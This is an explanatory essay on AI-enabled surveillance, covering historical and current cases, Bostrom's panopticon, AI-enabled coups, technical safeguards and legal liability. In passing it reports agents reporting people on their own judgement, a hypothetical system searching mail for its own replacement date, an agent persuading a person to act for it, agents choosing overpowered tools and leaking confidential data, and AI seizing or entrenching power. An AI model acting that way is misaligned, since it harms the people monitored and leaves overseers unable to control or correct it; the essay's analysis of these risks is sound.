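The Stasi had more informers in some regions than in others, so economists can test the long-term effects of surveillance on people. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared places on either side of internal administrative borders. They also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that isolates differences in the number of informers not caused by the local population. Without it, informers might appear to have made a region distrustful when the Stasi had sent them there because people already distrusted the state.

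In a study of East Germany, regions with more Stasi informers had persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification, and lower incomes. The 2016 version of the study also reports less social activity, less self-employment, higher unemployment and more people moving away during the 1990s and 2000s. Because the Stasi operated throughout the country, the study compares more surveillance with less and can't show what the country would have been like without any.

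It is uncertain how much of this would apply to surveillance by machine. Stasi informers were often colleagues or friends, so people who learned about them had good reason to trust each other less. A camera gives people less reason to suspect their neighbours, but it may give them just as much reason to distrust the government. Surveillance by machine therefore seems more likely to damage trust in institutions than trust between friends.

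### Face recognition and protest in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, tested whether AI helps an authoritarian government control unrest. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 in which police and other security bodies bought from face-recognition companies. One contract, from Heilongjiang Province in 2018, specified a system covering at least 30 million people. The researchers compared the contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news reports recorded between 2014 and 2020.

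Local police bought more face recognition in the three months after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would have been misleading, because the places with the most unrest were buying the most. Certain combinations of weather conditions, involving thunder, visibility and rain, predicted local unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers tested whether the same weather was followed by less unrest in places that already had more face recognition.

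One standard deviation more of the technology weakened the effect of the weather by about a quarter, or by about half when combined with more high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the software mattered. Face recognition bought by hospitals, schools and public banks had no clear effect either, so the result probably isn't due to modern local government in general. The evidence is only moderately strong, because in two of the four versions of the main test the result met only a loose standard of statistical significance.

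The study also shows that police departments needed less labour. A year after buying the technology, they were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after a first security contract that followed unrest, the companies had produced about 49% more software products, some of them for ordinary commercial customers, and were much more likely to have started exporting.

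Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Their data also can't show whether people in places with fewer protests are more contented or more frightened.

### A face scan that outranks a birth certificate

A more recent system comes from a democracy. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) were using a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which compares a photograph of a person's face with government databases. According to an official document the site later obtained, people could not decline the scan, and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years.

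Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that they treated a match as definitive, and that an officer could disregard a birth certificate if the app indicated that the person was not a citizen. Thompson is a political opponent of the programme, but if his account is accurate, a person whom the software misidentifies can't correct the mistake with the document most people would use. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had produced two different names for the same woman.

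This is much narrower than monitoring everyone, because an officer has to stop a person and point a phone at them. But it shows that a state can give a machine's output more weight than other evidence even when the machine is known to make mistakes.

### Bostrom's case for monitoring everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most serious argument for monitoring a whole population. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

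Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

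Most ways of preventing such a disaster fail if the weapon is easy to make. If governments suppressed the discovery, somebody would make it again. They couldn't remove glass and metal, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon, which is more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If each could destroy a city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, at least eight cities would still be destroyed.

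Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, and AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recordings to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both people and AI systems monitor the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a state could misuse the system.

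Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its economic output. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of what such a system would cost. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries but slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

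Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, because a government would need years to build a monitoring system and might have only days after a dangerous discovery. It could instead build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom acknowledges that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government only has to switch the system on.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. His argument gives one reason for stronger surveillance, which other reasons could outweigh. It applies mainly to weapons that individuals can make. If the danger is that one state has a strong incentive to attack another first, better control of its own citizens might even make war more likely.

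### Errors, dissent and rulers nobody can remove

Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. In a population of eight billion, software would need a false-alarm rate of only 0.01% to stay within that number. At the 2% rate of the best models in Flynt's simulated company, it would flag roughly 160 million people. Freedom officers could clear many of them, but the more often they dismiss alarms, the more likely they are to dismiss a real one.

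Anyone who isn't cleared needs a way to appeal. An appeal works if somebody with the power to reverse the decision looks at evidence that doesn't come from the monitoring system. If the state treats the system's record as the best evidence of everything, an innocent person can't offer anything that would outweigh it. A second AI system may not help, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

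Perfect enforcement would also make bad laws harder to change. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967, and some of those who helped change public opinion were breaking that law. A system that detected every offence would have put them in prison. Bostrom argues only for suppressing acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. But the same tags could detect an affair or a political meeting, and he accepts that they could help despotic governments protect themselves from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Even without arrests, the chilling effect might keep others quiet.

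The economist Bryan Caplan considers how long such a government could last. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he previewed the argument of *The totalitarian threat* (2008), his chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were fairly short-lived, or became milder after their leader died. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin, and China relaxed after Mao. Caplan asks whether this was inherent in totalitarianism or just luck.

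Caplan thinks a totalitarian state's survival depends on succession, because each new leader has to want to continue the system. A state that coexists with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it falls dangerously behind, but what they learn may weaken their belief in the system. He concludes that the great dangers are technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards world government, which would remove the outside examples. AI might help with succession by monitoring possible successors for signs of doubt, or by continuing to enforce a dead ruler's instructions.

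Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to take power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others, including the army, then use. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan the coup. The researchers consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to try, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

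These scenarios require AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks. No coup of this kind has taken place. If one did, pervasive monitoring would make it harder to reverse, because opponents would struggle to organise unnoticed and there would be fewer soldiers and officials who could change sides.

### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides accept that pervasive monitoring would be dangerous. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises Bostrom, but its author agreed in an exchange with a reader that Bostrom had offered only one consideration in favour of the panopticon, not a final verdict. The two sides disagree about several factual premises, and a reader can accept some of these without accepting the others.

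The blog essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* questions the threat, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. The first point is weaker if one person is enough to cause the catastrophe, so it applies best to weapons that destroy a single city. As for the second, stopping a whole field of research would require governments to monitor laboratories, though not everyone's homes.

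Bostrom's argument depends on software that catches practically every plotter without flagging an unmanageable number of innocent people, and nobody has demonstrated anything close to this. Someone preparing a weapon may be easier to recognise than someone leaking a document, because the materials and movements are visible, but this depends on the weapon. If the preparations look like cooking, software that catches the plotter will also flag many people who are just cooking.

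The two sides also differ over whether a state could restrict such a system to its original purpose. Bostrom hopes that each use could require approval from several independent bodies, and that cryptography could limit what each official sees. He sees no fundamental barrier to this but doesn't claim to know how likely it is in practice. Caplan's argument gives a reason for doubt, because independent bodies inside a country can lose their independence, and under a world government no other state would exist to help them regain it.

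A civilisation may never recover from a catastrophe it fails to prevent, or from a permanent tyranny it installs. Bostrom recognises that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. For the present, he suggests more limited measures, such as tracking dangerous equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These would address some of the most likely dangers without monitoring everybody, and they don't depend on settling the larger dispute over universal monitoring.

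### Whether reading by a machine wrongs anyone

Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, argued in the Washington Post in December 2005 that collection and processing by machine could not in itself invade privacy, because a computer "is not a sentient being". He was writing during a controversy over the government's interception of phone calls and emails, and he thought sifting by computer protected privacy, since it kept intelligence officers from reading most private information. By this reasoning, if software examined eight billion people and a human officer looked at only a few of them, the rest might have lost nothing.

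Part of this is hard to deny. Most people would rather have a spam filter scan their mail than have a stranger read it. If the surveying firm's agent opens Ruth's message about a medical appointment, finds nothing relevant to her list and keeps no record, it is hard to name anyone who now knows more about her.

In 2014, the security expert Bruce Schneier replied to this kind of argument by comparing computers with dogs. People don't mind undressing in front of a dog, because it can't remember the details or tell anybody. But a computer can store what it detects, and the people who control it can look at that later or change what it searches for. Posner's argument therefore works best for software that deletes everything it doesn't flag, and Ruth would have to trust that the software does so.

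Another reply comes from philosophers in the republican tradition, who define freedom as not being at someone else's mercy. If an official may look at Ruth's messages whenever he likes, she depends on his restraint even if he never looks. The philosopher Kevin Macnish holds that a person doesn't lose privacy until somebody gains access to the information, but that collecting it can still be wrong for other reasons. Both views allow that the collection may harm Ruth, so the disagreement is partly about what "privacy" means.

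Posner had in mind computers that searched for names and phone numbers and passed the results to a person. His argument is much weaker when the machine interprets, decides and acts. Suppose a system reads Ruth's messages, classifies her as unreliable and removes her from the promotion list. She loses the promotion even though no person has read her messages, and it makes no difference to her loss whether the system is sentient.

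A defender of Posner could still say that this wrong is unfair treatment and not an invasion of privacy. That may be right if the system's conclusion is false. But if the system correctly inferred that Ruth is pregnant and used this against her, the unfairness depends on information she had not agreed to share for that purpose. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. Using a medical email to decide a promotion violates those norms, whether a manager or a program does it. Ruth may even be worse off because nobody looked, since no one can explain the decision or notice that it was mistaken.

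### Rule through a machine and rule by one

In Bostrom's panopticon, people still rule through the machine, because they write the laws and a human officer decides what to do about each alarm. Under a machine authority, people must in practice obey the AI system's own decisions, whatever the law says about who is in charge. A government could move from the first arrangement to the second without deciding to. If officers have thirty seconds per alarm and get into trouble only when they overrule the software, they will soon approve nearly everything it recommends. By Thompson's account, the Mobile Fortify app already has this kind of authority over one narrow question, since its answer overrides a birth certificate.

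A machine authority would need no informers, and a human ruler with good enough software would need very few, so the supply of labour would no longer limit monitoring by either. Both would still need people to maintain power stations and computers until robots could do it, and those people could go on strike. The computer in *Colossus* overcame this by threatening to launch missiles, which not every system could do.

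The evidence from East Germany and China is about human governments, so it doesn't show what an AI system would do with power of its own. A human government monitors people to stay in office, to enrich its members or to prevent crime. A machine authority might have been assigned an ordinary goal, such as preventing war, and might monitor people only as far as they could interfere with that goal. It might also be less corrupt than any human police force, but if it weren't, people would have no means of correcting it.

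Caplan's argument about succession applies to a machine authority in modified form. Software doesn't grow old, so the authority would not face the death of its leader. But it would still need new hardware and probably new versions of itself, and each new version would be a successor whose goals might differ. If it refused all changes to avoid this, it would risk falling behind a rival, as a totalitarian state does when it shuts out foreign ideas, unless it were a single world authority with no rivals.

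The coups that Davidson and colleagues describe in *AI-enabled coups* are cases of rule through a machine, because the AI is loyal to somebody. They also suggest how this could lead to rule by a machine. A leader who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems no longer has to worry that people will refuse his orders, but if the AI systems disobey him, he has no soldiers or officials to use against them. Some precautions would therefore help against both dangers, as a reader's comment on the paper points out. The same reader suggests, more cynically, that leaders who fear such a coup might put their own allies in charge of the AI laboratories. That might prevent a rival from seizing power, but it would leave the public no better protected against the leaders or the machine.

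## Technical limits on what an AI system can observe

Someone who worries about what an operator might do with an AI system needs more than the operator's assurances, whether the operator is a government or a surveying firm. Most technical safeguards depend on the operator to set them up and leave them on, but a few keep working even if the operator would prefer that they didn't.

At the surveying firm, the director might want to know which employees are looking for other jobs. The agent might report Ruth on its own judgement, as models did in SurveilBench. A system with its own aims might search Tom's mail for the date of its own replacement. A safeguard that prevents one of these can be useless against another, depending largely on whether it limits what the system collects, what it can read, what it passes on or what it does.

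### Narrower permissions

Least privilege is the rule that a system gets only the access its present task requires. According to *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025), any extra right that an action needs should also end as soon as the action does. The firm could give its agent either of these permissions for Ruth's morning list:

| | Broad permission | Narrow permission |
|---|---|---|
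| Mail | Every mailbox in the firm | Ruth's inbox for the past seven days |
| Other sources | All calendars and shared files | Ruth's calendar for today |
| Actions | Read, edit, delete, and write to anyone | Read, and show Ruth the list |
| Duration | Until somebody withdraws it | Ten minutes each morning |
| Copies | An index and a memory with no end date | None after the list is finished |

On most days the two lists would be much the same. Under the narrow permission, the list would leave out a deadline that a client mentioned three weeks ago, and Ruth might then ask Tom for the broad permission.

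Many permissions used in practice are broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a type of access token for code repositories that gives an agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can open. Agents that have a choice also often pick a more powerful tool than they need. In a test of 544 scenarios that the paper cites, 6 of 11 agents did so in over 30% of cases. Because a model may not limit itself, the software around it has to enforce the limit.

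The right limit on an agent's access is hard to set in advance. A payroll program does one job, so an administrator can list the files it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can do the work of many different programs, and that agents typically have access to all their tools whether or not the task needs them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers are tempted to allow this because an agent's value lies in its flexibility. Newer systems try to work out the necessary permissions from each request, but requests can be ambiguous, and text that manipulates the agent may lead it to ask for too much access. If these systems grant too little access, they block legitimate work.

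Permissions can also change during a task. In an example from *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), an agent has to calculate a cost and then email the result. During the calculation, the only tool it can use is a calculator, so a hidden instruction it encounters then can't make it send an email.

Least privilege is most useful against an agent that reports people on its own judgement. With the narrow permission, the firm's agent could still use Ruth's list to mention a backdated survey, but it couldn't write to a regulator. A system looking for its replacement date would find only what people had written to Ruth. But the director can grant the broad permission at any time, perhaps to a second agent that Ruth never sees.

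### Deletion, switches and empty rooms

Short retention gives some protection even against the director, because he can't undo past deletions. If the firm deletes the agent's records after seven days and he becomes curious in November, he can extend the period from then on, but he can't recover what Ruth asked the agent in March. Deletion has to include the index, the memory, the logs and any backups, as Claire Vo's experience with Instinct showed. It doesn't remove the original messages, which a new agent could read in the mailbox.

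A switch that cuts a microphone's circuit prevents every program on the device from receiving sound through it, no matter who instructs the AI system. The mute button in a meeting app only stops that app from sending sound, so another program on the laptop may still be recording. A cover over a camera lens also blocks every program's view, but it leaves the microphone on. Most phones have no microphone switch, and a switch on one person's laptop doesn't stop a colleague's phone on the table from recording.

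A room without devices is one where people leave their phones, watches and smart glasses outside. Wi-Fi signals pass through ordinary walls, so equipment next door might in principle detect someone's presence, although published systems did badly in places where they had not been trained. A more likely failure is that someone types up the conversation afterwards on a work laptop, where the agent can read it.

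### Encryption and the assistant at the other end

End-to-end encryption protects a message only while it travels between devices, so an AI assistant on the sender's or recipient's device can still read it.

Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* describes a Meta employee's complaint that Muse, the company's AI agent, had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not given Muse access to other apps. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. Muse retrieved the text of Signal messages on Android phones and Macs by using general permissions from its initial setup, such as access to notifications. The tests did not reproduce this on an iPhone.

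Meta replied that Muse could use other apps only through permissions that users had explicitly granted, and that some of the incidents employees reported were hallucinations, in which the AI had made up the information. Meta's point about permissions is compatible with the test results, because a user who lets an agent see notifications may not realise that they contain private messages.

In November 2026, Signal responded by blocking AI agents by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri* (It's FOSS) explains the block's limits. On iPhones, the app blocks screenshots and screen recordings. On Android, it turns on similar protection the first time it detects an assistant trying to read the screen, but some phones don't let it detect this. Macs have no protection yet. Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to provide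 a simple way for developers to keep assistants out of their apps.

Even a perfect block on Ruth's phone would not keep the conversation private, because an assistant on any participant's device can expose all of it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends that AI features in encrypted apps be off by default, and lists group consent among the issues developers have to consider. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* notes that a person who pastes a chat into a chatbot may betray a confidence, even though this doesn't strictly break the encryption.

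An assistant could do all its work on the device. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) describes how designers usually choose between sending readable text to a server and accepting the limits of what the device can process. A model that fits on a laptop is generally less capable than one in a data centre. Processing on the device would keep Ruth's messages from the assistant's developer, but the surveying firm, which administers her work laptop, could still collect whatever the assistant produced.

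### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to avoid this choice. A server processes the data in an isolated part of its hardware, which should prevent the company that runs the server from reading it. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, such a service must guarantee that nobody can copy data off the machine, that the machine runs exactly the software the user expects, and that the user can remotely obtain proof of the machine's state, called attestation.

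*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how confidential computing works for a language model. Intel's processor keeps the program in encrypted memory, and Nvidia's technology extends the protection to the graphics chips that run the model and to the links between them. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software it loaded, which the user's software can check before sending anything. Together, these measures should protect the prompt and the answer throughout.

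The technology has reached ordinary consumers. On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its AI in WhatsApp. According to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026), the system's design prevents Meta from reading these conversations, so users don't have to rely only on a contractual promise.

Researchers have since found serious weaknesses in remote attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a user's software can verify a genuine server and still encrypt data for an attacker's machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof that a server is genuine to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's system for WhatsApp was among those affected.

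*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack that uses a small circuit board with parts costing $159. The attacker must already control the server's main software and needs one brief visit to install the board, which makes the server keep using old data as if it were new. On Intel's system, the researchers could read a protected program's memory and forge the proof that a server was running approved software. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's system was more limited and that no simple software patch is possible. *TEE.fail* is another attack that uses physical access to a server's memory connection.

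Intel and AMD say that DDRop falls outside the threats their products are meant to resist, because it requires physical access. That answer is reasonable for a customer worried about hackers on the internet, but much weaker for one who wants protection from the host, which keeps the machines in its own building. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention other routes to physical access, namely technicians, tampering during delivery and compulsion by law enforcement.

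As a partial remedy, *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation a machine belongs to. This would reveal if someone had diverted a connection elsewhere, but users would still have to trust that organisation to guard its premises. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, therefore don't regard the problem as solved.

Even without these flaws, confidential computing would hide Ruth's messages only from the host. The model still has to read them, and the surveying firm receives the model's answers. Attestation can show which model is running, but not whether it will report Ruth or use what it reads about Tom.

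### Reporting on groups

An operator can learn what many people are doing without seeing individual records. Anthropic has described Clio, a system that finds patterns in conversations with its Claude models without anyone reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains the system's four layers of privacy protection. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains them.

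In a test on almost 20,000 synthetic conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category. Tamkin and colleagues audited its results for 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the group descriptions. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside research groups each used it to study about 250,000 conversations and saw only the combined results. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) adds that a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from those results. The team failed, though it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project.

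In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) had more success attacking their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations with real ones from a public dataset, and assumed the attacker could add conversations and knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker recovered the target's medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. The automatic privacy check missed major leaks. The attack succeeded less often when Clio analysed more conversations at once.

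Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, because an outsider wouldn't know which weeks a study would cover, and the planted conversations would have to be selected by random sampling. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The Imperial audit doesn't settle this, since it tested what an outsider could learn from published results, not what someone could do by planting conversations.

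None of this restricts the operator. Anthropic's description of the threats it considered excludes its own handling of user data. Anthropic has also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam, so it could evidently trace a pattern back to the accounts behind it. A director with the same kind of tool could trace a pattern back to individual members of his staff.

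Totals also reveal more when the group is small. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining one shows high frustration, even if the software leaves that figure out. In a firm of forty, colleagues could often guess whose it was.

### Differential privacy

Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to give Clio a formal guarantee because it produces text. For numbers, the best-known guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ only in one person's data. A method M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

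P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A small ε (epsilon) means that any result is almost as likely with one version of Ruth's data as with another, so the result reveals little about her in particular. The method achieves this by adding randomness.

Randomised response is a simple example. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether they are looking for another job. Each person's device sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from someone who is looking as from someone who isn't, and a "no" is three times as likely from someone who isn't looking. That makes e^ε equal to 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

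If t of the 1,000 employees are looking, the company should expect 3t/4 + (1,000 − t)/4 "yes" answers, which is 250 + t/2. If it receives 300, it can estimate that t is about 100. Roughly 75 of the 300 answers come from people who are looking and 225 from people who aren't, so a "yes" from Ruth would raise the probability that she is looking from 10% to only 25%.

The randomness also makes the total less accurate. With 1,000 employees, the estimate's 95% range is about 46 to 154. At the surveying firm, which has a staff of forty, the estimate could easily be wrong by 10 in either direction, which makes it nearly useless.

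Repeated questions weaken the protection, which is a particular problem for continuous monitoring. If the company asked every day and the device chose at random each time, five "yes" answers in a row would raise the probability that Ruth was looking from 10% to 96%. The device can avoid this by choosing one answer and repeating it until the true answer changes.

If Ruth controls the device that adds the randomness, a director who wants to pry and any AI system that analyses the results receive only an unreliable answer. But the method works only for questions about groups. An agent needs her actual messages to make her list of tasks.

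### Whether agents respect the setting

An agent that reads real messages has to judge what it may pass on, and to whom. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, that depends on the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) lists five features that describe a flow of information: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which the sender sends it. Suppose Ruth tells her manager about a medical appointment so he can arrange cover. If the agent then mentions the appointment in a project update for a client, the recipient and the terms have changed. This violates her privacy, even though the agent had permission to read the message and reported it accurately.

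Fu and colleagues tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks. Each task gave the agent four pieces of information that the recipient needed and four that it should have withheld. Agents disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16% to 51% of tasks, depending on the model. They did so more often in reports to superiors than in messages to subordinates, and generally leaked more to people within the company than to outsiders. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't solve the problem.

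*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark covering models from the summer and autumn of 2026, tested 12 agents on 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and calendars. In one task, a recruiter wants to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate. The agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, includes details from a confidential background check it found among the files. No task required the agents to disclose anything private.

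Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's software leaked most often, in 94.4%. With OpenClaw instead of Claude Code, Opus 5's rate was 43.6%, so an operator can reduce leaks without changing the model. Over five attempts at each task, the share of tasks in which Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once rose to 46%.

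These rates would probably be much lower in an ordinary office, because Guo and colleagues wrote instructions that encouraged agents to include too much, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked something. The comparison between types of information may be more useful. On average, agents leaked 17% of credit card details but 85% of personal preferences and 77% of booking details. The agents were better at protecting information that looks secret than information that becomes sensitive because of who receives it, such as the time of Ruth's appointment.

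### Approval and records

A firm can also require a person to approve each message before the agent sends it. The approver must see the full text and the recipient. If Ruth approves everything her agent sends, it can't report her by email without her knowledge, though it could still leave a note in a shared folder if it can write files. A director who wants reports on his staff would approve them himself. An agent with its own aims might persuade a person to act for it, as Atlas did when it got Jenny to post its question. Requiring approval for Atlas's own messages wouldn't have stopped her post.

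People soon stop reading requests for approval if there are too many, and Jeong and colleagues report that many users turn the requests off. The firm could let the agent write to Ruth freely and hold back only messages to other people. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* proposes a similar arrangement, in which the software releases the information a task needs and asks for explicit authorisation to release anything more.

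Ruth would also benefit from a record of which of her messages an agent had opened, at whose request, and where it had sent any of the text. She wouldn't have time to read all of it, but the software could alert her when an agent opened her mail for somebody else's task. She could then object, and the director might hesitate before asking about her.

This works only if the director can't edit the record or use another agent that doesn't appear in it. Changes would be easier to discover if someone he doesn't control, such as a staff representative, kept a copy. An employee who really was stealing from the firm could also learn from the record that an investigation had begun.

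### The conflict with usefulness and oversight

AI assistants are useful because they can see so much, which limits how far a firm can take any of these safeguards. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, models that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more. DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations but conveyed only 53% of what recipients needed. This trade-off may not be inevitable, since Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least in Guo and colleagues' results while completing 97% of its tasks. Better judgement may therefore reduce what an agent discloses, but it doesn't reduce what the agent has to read, because the agent can't find a deadline in a message it isn't allowed to open.

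Overseers need logs of what the AI system did, and those logs also record people. If the agent writes to a regulator about Ruth, Tom has to find out what it had read. The log that shows this may contain passages from her mail, including messages about her health that Tom would otherwise have no reason to see. Without a log, he would have the same difficulty as people who tried to establish what happened in the matplotlib case, where the operator released no private logs.

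The log could store only the time and a reference number for each message, and Tom could look up the text if something went wrong. This would expose much less, but the reference would be useless if Ruth had since deleted the message. Similarly, if the firm deletes its logs after a week and discovers a false report after a month, nobody can reconstruct how the agent came to send it.

Overseers can't rely entirely on totals either. Anthropic found that poorly worded questions could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. When a question required Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it named one even if nothing had gone wrong. If Tom saw only a chart of rising complaints about the agent, he would have to read some of the conversations to tell whether the agent was getting worse or the software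 was misclassifying ordinary requests.

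## Legal limits on monitoring by AI systems

Many technical safeguards work only while the operator leaves them on. The law can give operators a reason to keep them on, because regulators can fine operators and employees can sue them. Neither can take such action against the AI system itself, because privacy and wiretapping laws bind people, companies and public bodies. A legal limit on an AI system is therefore always a limit on somebody who built it, deployed it or used what it found.

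Suppose Ruth asks the surveying firm's agent for her list of tasks. The agent opens an email in which she told a recruiter that she wants to leave because she is having treatment for her back and finds site work painful. Nobody has told it to report anything, but it forwards the email to her manager, who dismisses her a week later.

### Who intercepted the message

The agent can't be legally responsible for reading or forwarding the email. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which American courts often consult, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about a fare, and made the airline pay the customer.

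Several people used the agent here, though, since Ruth typed the request, Tom set the permissions, and the firm chose the product. Intent matters too, because the federal Wiretap Act, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2021), applies to any person who intentionally intercepts a communication. The firm intended the agent to read Ruth's mail but not to report on her. No court appears to have decided a case like this.

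Under US federal law, the email may not count as intercepted, because courts have mostly taken "intercept" to mean acquiring a message in transit, and this one was already in Ruth's mailbox. The Stored Communications Act covers stored messages, but it exempts access that the provider of the mail service has authorised, and an employer that runs its own mail system can count as the provider. Ruth's best claim may be for disability discrimination. Federal law forbids employers with 15 or more staff to dismiss someone because of a disability, regardless of how the manager found out about her back.

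In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places most duties on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process personal data. Here the controller is the firm, which gave the agent access to the mail. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a regulator can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. But a firm that let an agent read every mailbox and write to anyone would struggle to show that it was careful, especially if the developer had warned against such a set-up, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. If the agent had sent the email to a newspaper, the firm might also have had to notify the regulator of a data breach within 72 hours.

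### Ruth's case in the European Union

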